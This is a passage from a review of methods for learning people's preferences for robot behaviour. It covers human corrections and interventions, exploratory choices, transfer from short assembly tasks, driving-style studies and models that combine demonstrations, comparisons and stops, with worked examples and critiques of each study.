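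The 2026 timing analysis also tested which features of the robot's motion prompt people to step in. A model with seven features predicted interventions better than one that assumed, as earlier work often does, that only path efficiency matters. Removing efficiency or direction of movement made the predictions worse for some groups of corrections, while removing distance to the goal often improved them. People may therefore respond more to where the robot seems to be heading than to how far it has to go.

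The timing of a correction can help a robot infer the person's goal before the correction is finished. When people took hold of the arm within the first 90% of its path, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred their goals more accurately from timing, grip position and first movement than from position and movement alone. When later corrections were included, adding timing made the inference less accurate. Timing also didn't help after the person had let go, because by then the arm was usually at the goal.

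Wang and colleagues (2025) found only weak positive correlations between physical effort and precision (0.01 to 0.18), so the force of a push is a very weak indicator of how precise the correction is. They take these correlations as support for another common assumption, that people trade effort against precision, so that a harder push signals a more careful correction.

### Does silence mean approval?

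Some methods also learn from the moments when a person does nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a person who leaves the robot alone shows that its actions are good enough. In their model,

P(she steps in) = Φ(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot's action − c),

where c is the effort of stepping in. Suppose her own action is worth 5 and she expects the robot's to be worth 3. If c is 1, she steps in 84% of the time. If c is 3, she does so only 16% of the time, although the robot is behaving just as badly. Her silence may mean that the robot is doing well, that stepping in is too much trouble, or that she wrongly expects the robot to recover.

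Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After 12 attempts with a person supervising, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while methods that imitated the same kind of data improved little. In a study with ten other people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current situation, so it cannot represent someone who waits for the robot to fail in a way that is easy to fix. It also assumes that people know how the robot will behave.

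In the experiment with coloured shapes, the absence of a correction was a fairly good sign that an attempt would succeed. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people did not correct between 3% and 11% of the attempts that were heading for failure, depending on the robot. Between 4% and 7% of uncorrected attempts failed. People also unnecessarily corrected 10% of the more capable robot's good attempts and 2% of the less capable robot's.

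How reliably a lack of correction indicates success also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose people miss 10% of failures and needlessly correct 5% of successes. If the robot would fail in a quarter of its attempts without correction, about 3% of the uncorrected attempts are failures. If it would fail in three-quarters, 24% are. An engineer who counts every uncorrected attempt as a success would therefore mislabel a much larger share of them with the worse robot, even if its supervisor were equally attentive.

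Silence during an attempt is weak evidence of approval. People often let the less capable robot complete 95% of its path before they corrected it. A reward model that treated every moment without a correction as approved would learn that nearly all of a path to the wrong hole was acceptable, when the person may not have known yet where the robot was going.

The steady-decline method instead assumes that the robot's behaviour is getting worse during the same moments, even if the person still finds it acceptable. Both assumptions can hold, since a score may fall for several seconds before it is low enough to prompt an intervention. But if the person recognises the robot's target only at the last moment, her opinion may have dropped suddenly, and the earlier pairs would record a decline she never noticed.

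### Robots trained on corrections

Several methods use corrections to train a robot's policy directly, without a separate reward model. *OHP-RL* (2026) pairs the person's action with the one the robot proposed at the same moment, and treats the person's as preferred. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) labels a fixed number of actions before each intervention as undesirable. This is a stronger assumption than assuming that actions get steadily worse before an intervention, because it treats those actions as bad, not just worse than earlier ones.

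In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use a program that predicts where the robot would have gone without the correction and assumes that the person would also prefer the same correction at each of the next few positions. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations that the robot might reach, but looking too far ahead applies the correction where it no longer fits. For instance, a driver who steers left to avoid a parked car would not keep steering left after passing it.

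In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms on pairs built from an operator's corrections. The tasks were to pick up a banana, fold a towel, cook a carrot in a pot and put a lemon in a drawer. In one condition, the operator wore a headset that showed the robot's next 1.5 seconds of movement, so that she could step in before a mistake. In the other, she watched the robot without a preview and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. While she steered, the policy kept proposing movements. The researchers paired each rejected proposal with what the robot did from the same position.

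The researchers then trained policies in two ways. One method imitated the corrections and ignored the rejected proposals, while the other learned from the pairs. Both also used the original demonstrations. The table shows average success over the four tasks, with 25 attempts per task and the smallest number of demonstrations.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | A mixture of both |
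|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Learning from pairs | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Learning from pairs was clearly better than imitating the same corrections when people had the preview, but had no advantage when they didn't. A correction made after an error often begins with a movement to recover from it, and a policy trained on that correction may learn to repeat the movement when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that policies trained on corrections made without the preview made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times as often as those trained on corrections made with it. This is a concern for home robots, whose users will often have no preview and may step in late, as most people did with the coloured shapes.

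The results for the mixture are harder to explain. Combining the two kinds of correction helped imitation but made learning from pairs far worse than using either kind alone. Imitating the mixture also worked about as well as learning from pairs with the preview. Each result comes from only five episodes of corrections per task, so another set might give a different ranking. The table is still better evidence of what the pairs contribute than Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, in which success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% across all amounts of demonstration data, because that comparison changed both the preview and the training method.

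### Learning from what people try out

People also reveal some of their preferences when they explore what a robot can do. For *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. The signals indicated, for example, that the robot was searching or had found something. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from thousands of options.

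Participants could answer queries by picking the best of three behaviours, or browse up to a hundred behaviours and try any of them on the robot. They could switch freely between the two. On average, each person tried about 73 behaviours and answered about 15 queries. Trying a behaviour took 9 seconds, and answering a query took 27.

A query records which option a person liked best, but someone may try a behaviour out of curiosity and dislike it. Dennler and colleagues therefore did not assume that people preferred the behaviours they tried to the ones they ignored. They assumed only that the behaviours a person tried had something in common, as did the ones she ignored. They trained a neural network to describe each behaviour by a list of numbers, or features, using groups of three. Two behaviours, X and Y, came from the same set and the third, Z, from the other:

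loss = max(distance(X, Y) − distance(X, Z) + margin, 0).

The loss falls as X and Y move closer together and Z moves further away. Training this way produces features that may matter to people, but a reward model still has to learn from other answers how much each user likes them.

To test the features, the researchers had 42 new people rank ten sets of five behaviours. They trained a reward model for each person on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. For videos and sounds, the most accurate reward models used features learned from exploration together with a standard method for compressing recordings. For head movements, features from exploration did no better than those from an untrained network.

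The method also has to interpret what it means when a person ignores an option, since they may never have noticed it among a hundred others. People explore partly because the robot is new to them, so Dennler and colleagues expect the method to work less well with users who already know the robot and have settled on the behaviours they like.

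## Predicting what people do or want from an earlier task

A robot often has to help a person with a task it has never seen her do, so it has to rely on what she did in another task. Two studies tested how well such data carry over. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, measured what people do, using the order in which they assembled a small model to predict the order in which they would assemble a larger one. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, measured what people want by comparing their own driving with the kind of car they later chose to ride in.

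### From a short assembly to a long one

A robot that can predict a worker's next step can fetch the right part in advance. *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues, 2021) makes such predictions for IKEA furniture by learning the common patterns from people who have already done the same job. This approach requires somebody to demonstrate the whole job first. A canonical task, a short stand-in for the real one, avoids that requirement.

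In the 2021 canonical-task study, 19 graduate students assembled a model aeroplane in 17 steps, which took just under nine minutes on average. The canonical task had six steps and took under four minutes. It included screwing in a short bolt, which is easy, and a long one, which is physically harder. Participants also threaded a wire through three small spacers, which takes concentration, and a long wire through six, which takes both concentration and effort. They could therefore show whether they preferred to do the hard work first or leave it until the end.

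Participants first tried each action and rated how much physical and mental effort it took. They then had five minutes to plan the order they thought would be fastest. The researchers varied which model people assembled first, so for some participants the program "predicted" an assembly they had already done.

The program used a linear reward with six features:

reward of a step = w₁ × same part + w₂ × same tool + w₃ × (1 − ψ) × physical effort + w₄ × ψ × physical effort + w₅ × (1 − ψ) × mental effort + w₆ × ψ × mental effort.

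"Same part" is 1 if the step uses the same part as the previous step and 0 otherwise, and "same tool" is defined in the same way. ψ is the share of the task already completed, so it rises from 0 to 1. None of the features is specific to aeroplanes, so the same weights can apply to both tasks.

Suppose a person has two actions left, with physical efforts of 2 and 6, and does one when ψ is 0 and the other when ψ is 1. If she does the easy one first, her early effort is 2 and her late effort is 6, and if she does the hard one first, these are reversed. She will do the hard action last if her weight on late effort is larger than her weight on early effort. The two efforts add up to 8 in either order, so only the difference between the weights affects her choice.

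To learn the weights, the program starts from a guess and works out how a person with those weights would do the canonical task. It then updates the weights as it would after a push on a robot arm, except that it compares the feature totals in the person's demonstration with those expected under the current weights. If someone stays with the same part three times and the current weights predict two, the weight on "same part" rises. The program repeats this until the totals match. It then applies the weights to the aeroplane and, at each step, predicts the action that leads to the highest total reward over the rest of the assembly.

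### How much the learned weights added

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correct steps out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice among the available actions | 54.3% | 9.2 |
| Random weights on the six features | 82.8% | 14.1 |
| Weights learned from the canonical task | 86.6% | 14.7 |

The learned weights beat random choice by 32 points, but random weights on the same features achieve most of that gain. Even a crude reward can get many steps right because few actions remain near the end of the assembly and the aeroplane has four propellers that each need the same action. The learned weights beat random weights by 3.8 points, or about two more correct steps for every three aeroplanes. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for this gain.

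Some of the 3.8 points may reflect habits that most people share. If nearly everyone likes to stay with the same part, weights learned from a stranger would also beat random ones. The instruction to plan for speed may also have made people's orders more alike. Predicting each person's actions with someone else's weights would show how much of the gain is personal, but the study did not include this comparison.

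The learned weights mattered more at the first step, when three actions were available and the program had not yet seen the person work on the aeroplane. The program predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 people. Guessing would get about six right on average, and 11 or more only about one time in 40. However, if most people began with the same action, always predicting that action might have worked equally well.

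The program correctly predicted 15 of one participant's 17 steps. This participant liked to leave physically hard work until the end, but the last three actions in the canonical task also happened to be more mentally demanding than the first three. The program wrongly inferred that the participant also preferred to leave mentally demanding work until the end, which caused its two mistakes.

The other person did the mentally demanding actions early in the canonical task, and the program correctly predicted that they would begin the aeroplane with a propeller. It also predicted that they would screw on the propeller hub soon afterwards, but they left that until the end. Based on the person's written answers, Nemlekar and colleagues suspect that this person was afraid of breaking the propellers during the remaining work. This concern did not arise with the bolts, wires and spacers of the canonical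 task, so repeating that task would not have revealed it.

### A robot that acts on the predictions

No robot helped with the assembly in 2021. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) had 18 new people assemble the aeroplane twice with a robot that brought the parts. In one condition, the robot waited for a request. In the other, it predicted the next action, reached for the parts and selected them on a screen, so the person only had to confirm. If the prediction was wrong, the robot had to go back to its starting position.

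People waited about 174 seconds for the robot that predicted their actions, 5% less than the 184 seconds they waited for the robot that didn't. The whole assembly took about 590 seconds with either robot, and the difference was not significant. Even so, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the robot that made predictions. They rated it as more intelligent but not more trustworthy, perhaps because neither robot delivered a part without permission.

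The robot could also revise its weights during the assembly. After a wrong prediction, it combined the steps it had seen with its best guess at the remaining ones, and learned new weights from the whole sequence. The researchers used the recorded assemblies to compare three versions of the method.

| Starting weights | Revised during the assembly? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the canonical task | Yes | 81.8% |
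| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the canonical task | No | 76.9% |

Revising the weights added 4.9 points, while starting from the canonical task added 2.6 points to a robot that was already revising them. A robot that started with random weights and revised them did at least as well as one that used only the canonical task. Watching someone do the real job therefore seems about as useful as four minutes of a stand-in task, although the canonical task provides information before the job begins.

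The robot's suggestions may have inflated these figures. A person with no strong preference about the next step can confirm the parts already selected, which counts as a correct prediction. The planning period before each assembly limits this effect, but participants reported that the suggestions made it easier to remember what came next.

The 2023 method also partly addressed concerns missing from the canonical task. If a person did an action much earlier or later than the robot had predicted, the robot showed a list of possible reasons, such as the space a part takes up, and asked whether any applied. Seven of the 18 people had considered space, but it changed the order of actions enough to trigger the question for only four of them.

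Nemlekar and colleagues therefore tested the questions on ten more people, after removing "same part" from the reward and putting it on the list. Accuracy was 84% when the robot could ask and 71% when it could not. A missing feature can therefore lower accuracy by 13 points, but the researchers had chosen a feature they knew to be important. The method would not help with fragile propellers unless somebody had thought to put breakage on the list.

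### Choosing a short task that separates people

The 2021 researchers designed their canonical task by hand and refined it in pilot studies. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, developed two scores for choosing one automatically. Both start by sorting all possible weights into groups that would produce the same behaviour in the short task. Information gain measures how finely the task divides people:

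information gain = −Σ Pᵢ × log₂ Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of possible weights in group i. The other score, behavioural equivalence, concerns one particular long task. It is the chance that two people who behave alike in the short task will also behave alike in the long one.

For example, suppose people differ only in how much they value keeping the same part over keeping the same tool, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally common. In the long task, everyone below 0.5 works in one order and everyone above 0.5 works in another.

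| Where the short task divides people | Information gain (bits) | Behavioural equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because everyone has to follow the same order | 0 | 0.50 |
| At 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| At 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| At 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 2 | 1 |

The task in the last row gives the most information about each person, but the one above it predicts this long task just as well and could be shorter. If the robot will help with several different jobs, the extra information may be worth the time.

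The researchers tested information gain on 22 people who played an online game about assembling a satellite. Predictions based on the highest-scoring short task were 42% accurate, compared with 36% for the lowest-scoring one. Since the lowest-scoring task forced everyone to follow the same order, 36% is roughly the accuracy the program could achieve without knowing anything about the person. Many players changed their preferences between tasks, which limited how accurate predictions from any short task could be.

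In the behavioural equivalence study, 19 students assembled the model aeroplane with a robot arm. Prediction accuracy was 81% with a high-scoring short task and 75% with a low-scoring one. In the low-scoring task, any two actions that shared a tool also shared a part, so the program could not determine whether people wanted to keep the same tool or the same part. Across these studies, knowing something about the individual improved predictions by about 3 to 6 points.

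### How people drive and how they want to be driven

People in the aeroplane studies had the same role in both tasks, but those in the driving study first drove and later rode as passengers. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode along parts of the route in four driving styles: a replay of their own driving, a replay of another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed wobbles in the steering so participants would not recognise their own drive.

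Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was by averaging measures such as distance to the car ahead, braking distance and speed in turns. After each ride, participants rated how much they would like that style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred another style to their own in at least one of the four test drives. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). However, the analysis treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

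The preference also depended on the situation. People wanted the car to drive clearly more defensively than they did when it had to change lanes with another car coming up fast, and when it stopped at a light before turning left. In an easier lane change, several people had driven more defensively than any of the other cars they were shown, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than their own. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was a replay of their own driving.

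Depending on the drive, between 80% and 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred and of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style, and the correlation between supposed and actual style was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. People may also have liked a ride for other reasons and then assumed it resembled their own driving, since they gave both ratings in the same interview.

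The study leaves open whether a person's driving style predicts how defensive a car they want relative to other people. Basu and colleagues do not report the correlation between actual and preferred style, and the two correlations they do report are compatible with any value from about −0.1 to 0.8. If the true correlation is high, an engineer could record how someone drives and make the car somewhat more cautious than that person's own driving. If it is near zero, the recording would be almost no help in predicting what that person wants as a passenger.

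### Why a driver's actions can mislead

A driver may drive the way she likes best and still dislike the same driving style as a passenger. At the wheel, she knows when the car will brake because her foot is on the pedal, but as a passenger she finds out as it happens.

Suppose braking late saves her time worth 2 units of reward. If the jolt takes away 1 unit when she drives and 3 when she is a passenger, late braking gives her a net gain of 1 as a driver and a net loss of 1 as a passenger. A program trained on her driving would correctly infer that she accepts late braking when she drives, but would then make the car brake too late for her as a passenger. Recording more of her driving would increase the program's confidence without correcting the error.

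Horswill and McKenna, in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, isolated the effect of role by showing 96 drivers the same kind of video simulation. They asked half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds, but the two groups did not differ significantly in following distance, overtaking or the gaps they would accept in traffic. This suggests that a person's role affects some features of the reward more than others.

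Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, compared risk ratings from several groups, one of which drove a 180-kilometre route. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and people who only observed gave the highest. A car trained on observers' ratings might therefore drive more cautiously than one trained on drivers' ratings. But in experiments on curves, passengers accepted higher speeds than drivers chose, so being a passenger does not always make people more cautious.

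### Later tests, including real roads

Researchers can ask people to drive as they would like to be driven, but in one study these demonstrations were about as aggressive as the participants' normal driving. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive normally for the first half of a German motorway route, then demonstrate the style they would want from an automated car. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their normal driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations 0.36, which was not a significant difference.

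The same people then sat in the passenger seat while an automated car with a safety driver drove them along the route. Its style was much more defensive, averaging 0.18, yet 26 of the 42 later named it as a style they would want. Many people evidently accepted a style they had not demonstrated, but the result doesn't show that they preferred it to their own, because they could choose more than one style and had experienced only one as passengers.

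Vasile and colleagues also found some support for matching a car's driving style to its user's. On a scale from −3 to 3, average comfort was 2.26 among the 23 people who drove defensively, as the car did, and 1.83 among the 19 who drove more aggressively. But nobody rode in an aggressive car, so the defensive drivers may have liked the similarity, or they may give higher ratings to any car.

*The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier road test in which a human driver simulated automated driving. People generally preferred the defensive style, and assertive drivers did not necessarily prefer the way they drove themselves. These results agree with the simulator study by Basu and colleagues.

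In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had fourteen people drive a simulator that moved like a real car, then ride in it as an automated car and adjust its driving on a touchscreen. The settings included how strongly the car cornered and how much room it left when overtaking. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the centre of its lane and left larger gaps. Part of this difference probably comes from the software, because a computer can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the passenger prefers, so the lower speeds and larger gaps are better evidence of what people wanted.

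Other simulator studies have had more mixed results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some people preferred a style like their own, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. By contrast, the 24 participants in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* responded more positively to a replay of their own drive than to other automated styles.

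A study at the University of Leeds suggests how both kinds of result could be right. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* found that people were more comfortable with a defensive style recorded from a human driver than with an aggressive one. In a later analysis of the same experiment, *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues found that people were more comfortable when the car's speed and position in the lane were closer to their own. A person may want a car that drives roughly as she does, but with more caution. She would then prefer a replay of her own driving to a fast or mechanical style, but would like a slightly gentler version even more.

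People also choose a driving system for more than its driving style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though its lane changes were quite unlike their own, apparently because they valued not having to intervene. A reward model that scores only the car's movements would miss this preference.

### The missing direct comparison

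None of these studies shows whether abstract comparisons or in-task preferences are the better source of data. Researchers would have to collect both from the same people about the same robot, train a separate reward model on each, and test how well each model predicts what those people later do. No published study appears to have done this. Research on video and live robots mostly compares one set of opinions with another, while the exoskeleton studies tested in-task answers without asking anyone to judge recordings.

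The experiment would be feasible. Suppose a model trained on judgements of recordings correctly predicts 65% of people's later choices, one trained on in-task preferences predicts 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers would then need about 330 later choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person made ten choices, the experiment would need somewhat more than 33 people, because choices by the same person tend to be alike.

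A person can judge many clips in the time it takes to try two settings of a real robot. To be fair to both sources, the researchers should compare the models after equal numbers of answers and again after equal amounts of the person's time. They should also repeat some questions in each condition to measure retest agreement.

The choice of final test could also favour in-task data. If people make their later choices straight after a short trial with the robot, the test closely resembles the in-task training data. A better test would let them use the robot for a week or two and record which behaviour they keep. They should also have the same role as in ordinary use, so a test of an automated car should record what people choose as passengers.

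## Mixing several kinds of data in one reward model

An engineer who has demonstrations, comparisons and corrections from the same person can use them all to train one reward model. Each kind of data needs a rule for how likely the person's act would be under any given reward. For a linear reward, the program then multiplies the probabilities:

P(weights | all the data) ∝ P(demonstrations | weights) × P(corrections | weights) × P(comparisons | weights) × P(weights).

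The last term is the probability of each set of weights before any data arrive. The formula assumes that the same weights underlie everything the person does, and that her mistakes in one kind of feedback are unrelated to her mistakes in another.

### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed DemPref, which uses demonstrations to narrow the possible rewards and comparisons to refine them. It has five steps:

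1. The person demonstrates the task, for example by steering the arm from a keyboard.
2. The program takes many candidate sets of weights and multiplies the probability of each by exp(β × the demonstration's reward under those weights).
3. It searches for the query with the highest information gain after costs, and stops if none is worth asking.
4. The person watches the trajectories and picks one.
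5. The program updates the probabilities with her answer and returns to step 3.

Suppose that β is 1, and that a person may or may not mind a tilted mug and may want it carried low or high. These preferences combine into four candidate reward functions, all equally likely. She first demonstrates a level carry at middling height, which earns a reward of 2 under the two candidates that penalise tilt and 0 under the other two. She then compares a low carry with a high one, which differ in reward by 3, and picks the low one.

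| Candidate | At the start | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds tilt, wants it low | 25% | 44% | 84% |
| Minds tilt, wants it high | 25% | 44% | 4% |
| Ignores tilt, wants it low | 25% | 6% | 11% |
| Ignores tilt, wants it high | 25% | 6% | 1% |

The demonstration resolves nearly all the uncertainty about tilt, and the comparison provides the information about height that the demonstration lacks. Without the demonstration, the same answer to the comparison would leave the first and third candidates tied at 48% each.

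The result depends on β, which sets how much weight the program gives the demonstration. With β at 0.1, the demonstration would raise the probability that she minds tilt from 50% to only 55%, instead of 88%. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most of their experiments and 0.2 for a flawless simulated demonstration. In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, a demonstration's probability depends on everything else the person could have done, but the DemPref formula used in step 2 leaves those alternatives out. A candidate can therefore gain probability by scoring the demonstration highly, even if it scores some other trajectory higher.

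Bıyık and colleagues argue mathematically that asking questions after the demonstration yields at least as much information as asking them before, because the program can choose questions about whatever the demonstration left unclear. In simulations, this advantage was consistent but small. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. In three simulated tasks, the program learned the reward as accurately from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone. With a simulated robot arm, however, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, which the researchers attribute to the demonstrations' poor quality. Several flawed demonstrations can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

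### What people thought of DemPref

Fifteen people trained a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers picked these numbers because simulated users had reached similar accuracy with either set. They trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, then ran it on the real robot in a new layout.

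People rated the DemPref robot as better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref in future. Both differences were statistically significant. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, and the robots trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases, the learned reward put so much weight on avoiding the block that, when the block stood closer to the robot, reaching past it no longer increased the total reward.

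However, people did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes for 15 queries, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found the queries hard to interpret. This may be partly because the study chose its pairs by volume removal, which can favour nearly identical trajectories. For their later tests of information gain, the researchers computed the features of 500,000 possible queries in advance, so the program only had to search a list.

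The study is good evidence that a few comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations. It had no condition with comparisons alone, so the evidence for including the demonstration comes from the simulations. The researchers also told all participants what the robot should do, so the study did not test personal preferences.

### Adding corrections

DemPref can learn weights only for features that an engineer has listed. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaced the list with a neural network that scores the robot's states directly, and added corrections to the training data. In the paper's example, a factory worker teaches an arm to attach a chair leg. She first guides the arm through the whole job by hand, then pushes it when it holds the leg at the wrong angle, and finally ranks several of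 its attempts. If nobody had listed the leg's angle as a feature, a linear reward could not represent the reason for her push.

The program distorts the person's demonstrated path slightly in various ways and trains the network to score the original above the distorted versions. It does the same when she corrects part of a motion, and her rankings supply further comparisons. The method then computes a high-scoring path directly instead of using reinforcement learning, which would need trial and error that could be slow and unsafe with someone's hand on the arm. In a user study, participants preferred working with robots that learned this way to robots that used imitation methods combining several kinds of feedback.

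The distorted paths are also alternatives that the person never saw. They will usually be worse than her own path if she demonstrates carefully, but if her hand shakes, a slightly smoother path may be closer to what she wanted, and the network would learn to score it lower than hers.

An engineer who combines several sources also has to decide how much each should count. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) object in *MAVRL* that the balance in Mehta and Losey's method depends on design choices, such as how often the program samples each kind of data. MAVRL gives each kind of feedback its own probability rule and trains one network on all the feedback together. The engineer doesn't have to set the balance directly, but still has to estimate how noisy each kind of feedback is, and those estimates affect the balance much as β does in DemPref.

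### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Baur and colleagues combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. A stop is the moment at which a person halts the robot without showing it what to do instead. They assume that

chance of stopping now = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall),

where an action's shortfall is how much worse it is than the best one available, older shortfalls count for less, and λ measures the person's impatience. If λ is 0.5, a first action with a shortfall of 1 has a 39% chance of making her stop the robot. If she lets it pass, the old shortfall loses half its weight, and she then sees another action just as bad, the total is 1.5 and the chance is 53%. This rule allows for people who put up with several poor movements before acting, and unlike the steady-decline pairs in the study of 876 corrections, it does not require the behaviour to have become worse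 at every moment.

The reward network produces a mean and a variance for every action in every state, so the researchers could see where each kind of feedback left the reward uncertain. They compared the results in small grid worlds.

| Feedback | What it determines well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the demonstrated path | Rewards in places the path never reached |
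| Comparisons | Approximate rewards over a wide area | Whether places that good paths often cross are valuable in themselves |
| Ratings | Where the goal is | Rewards in the area around it |
| Stops | What to avoid | Which of the acceptable behaviours is best |

They then trained policies on the learned rewards and scored the policies by the true reward. In the next table, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

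| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid world with a sparse reward | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid world with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

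The combination was never far below the best single kind of data except in the landing task, where demonstrations alone did better. It is therefore a sensible choice when an engineer cannot tell beforehand which kind will work. But the combination also had more data, since it used the full amount of all four kinds. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of samples, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the three control tasks. In the grid worlds, using only one informative kind was often better. This comparison fixed the number of samples rather than the time needed to collect them, and a person may need far longer for a demonstration than for a comparison.

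Mixing sources protected the policy from errors in some of them. In the cliff world, the researchers made one kind of feedback less reliable than the model assumed. The policy kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% when it was demonstrations. This matters for robots that are hard to steer, since DemPref's users struggled to give demonstrations.

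Metz and colleagues had earlier compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, mostly involving cars or robots that walk, run or swim. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar states and actions, and descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The two descriptive kinds usually worked best, but demonstrations worked best in the swimming task.

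They also averaged the scores of all six reward models. For one running robot, the average trained a policy as well as the best single model did, but for a walking robot it was no better than a typical single model. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, which makes an average hard to interpret. In Baur and colleagues' tests, averaging scored 55 in the cliff world and 60 in the landing task, compared with 100 and 94 for training on all the data together.

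### What simulated people cannot show

No person gave feedback in either study. Programs calculated the ratings, comparisons and stops from a known reward, and expert policies supplied the demonstrations. The researchers added random errors in some tests. The results show how much each kind of feedback would reveal if people behaved as the probability rules assume.

Descriptions may have succeeded because a program produced them by averaging the true reward over a group of similar states. A person would have to look at a set of joint angles and speeds and give it a number, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such judgements would be difficult. They also gave every reward model 10,000 items. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. The same number of corrections would almost certainly take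 much longer, because the person has to produce a better movement for each one.

A harder problem is that people may not express the same reward in every kind of feedback. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, people tended to want a more defensive car than their own driving suggested. A program that multiplied the evidence from their driving and from their answers as passengers would reach a compromise that might suit them in neither role. Random noise in simulated feedback doesn't reproduce this problem, because random errors average out with more data, while a difference between roles remains. One remedy would be to make the person's role an input to the reward model, much as Baek and colleagues did with walking speed. The program could then learn how well someone's driving predicts what they want as a passenger, but only from people who had supplied both kinds of data.

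### Reward models trained on a million videos

Several reward models from 2026 avoid most of this labelling by learning from videos of many robots doing many tasks. RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, starts from a vision-language model and learns to score a video from 1 to 5 by how much progress the robot made on a written instruction. Its training set of about 45,000 trajectories includes videos of successes that another AI model paired with instructions the robot had not followed, which creates examples of failure without new recordings.

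Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, uses a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It is trained on about a million trajectories, including videos of people working in kitchens. A program forms the training pairs in three ways, shown here for the instruction "put the mug on the table".

| Kind of pair | Better video | Worse video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | A robot puts the mug on the table | A robot drops the mug |
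| Different tasks | A robot puts the mug on the table | A robot opens a drawer |
| Rewinding | The mug moves from the cabinet to the table | The same video, which then runs partly backwards |

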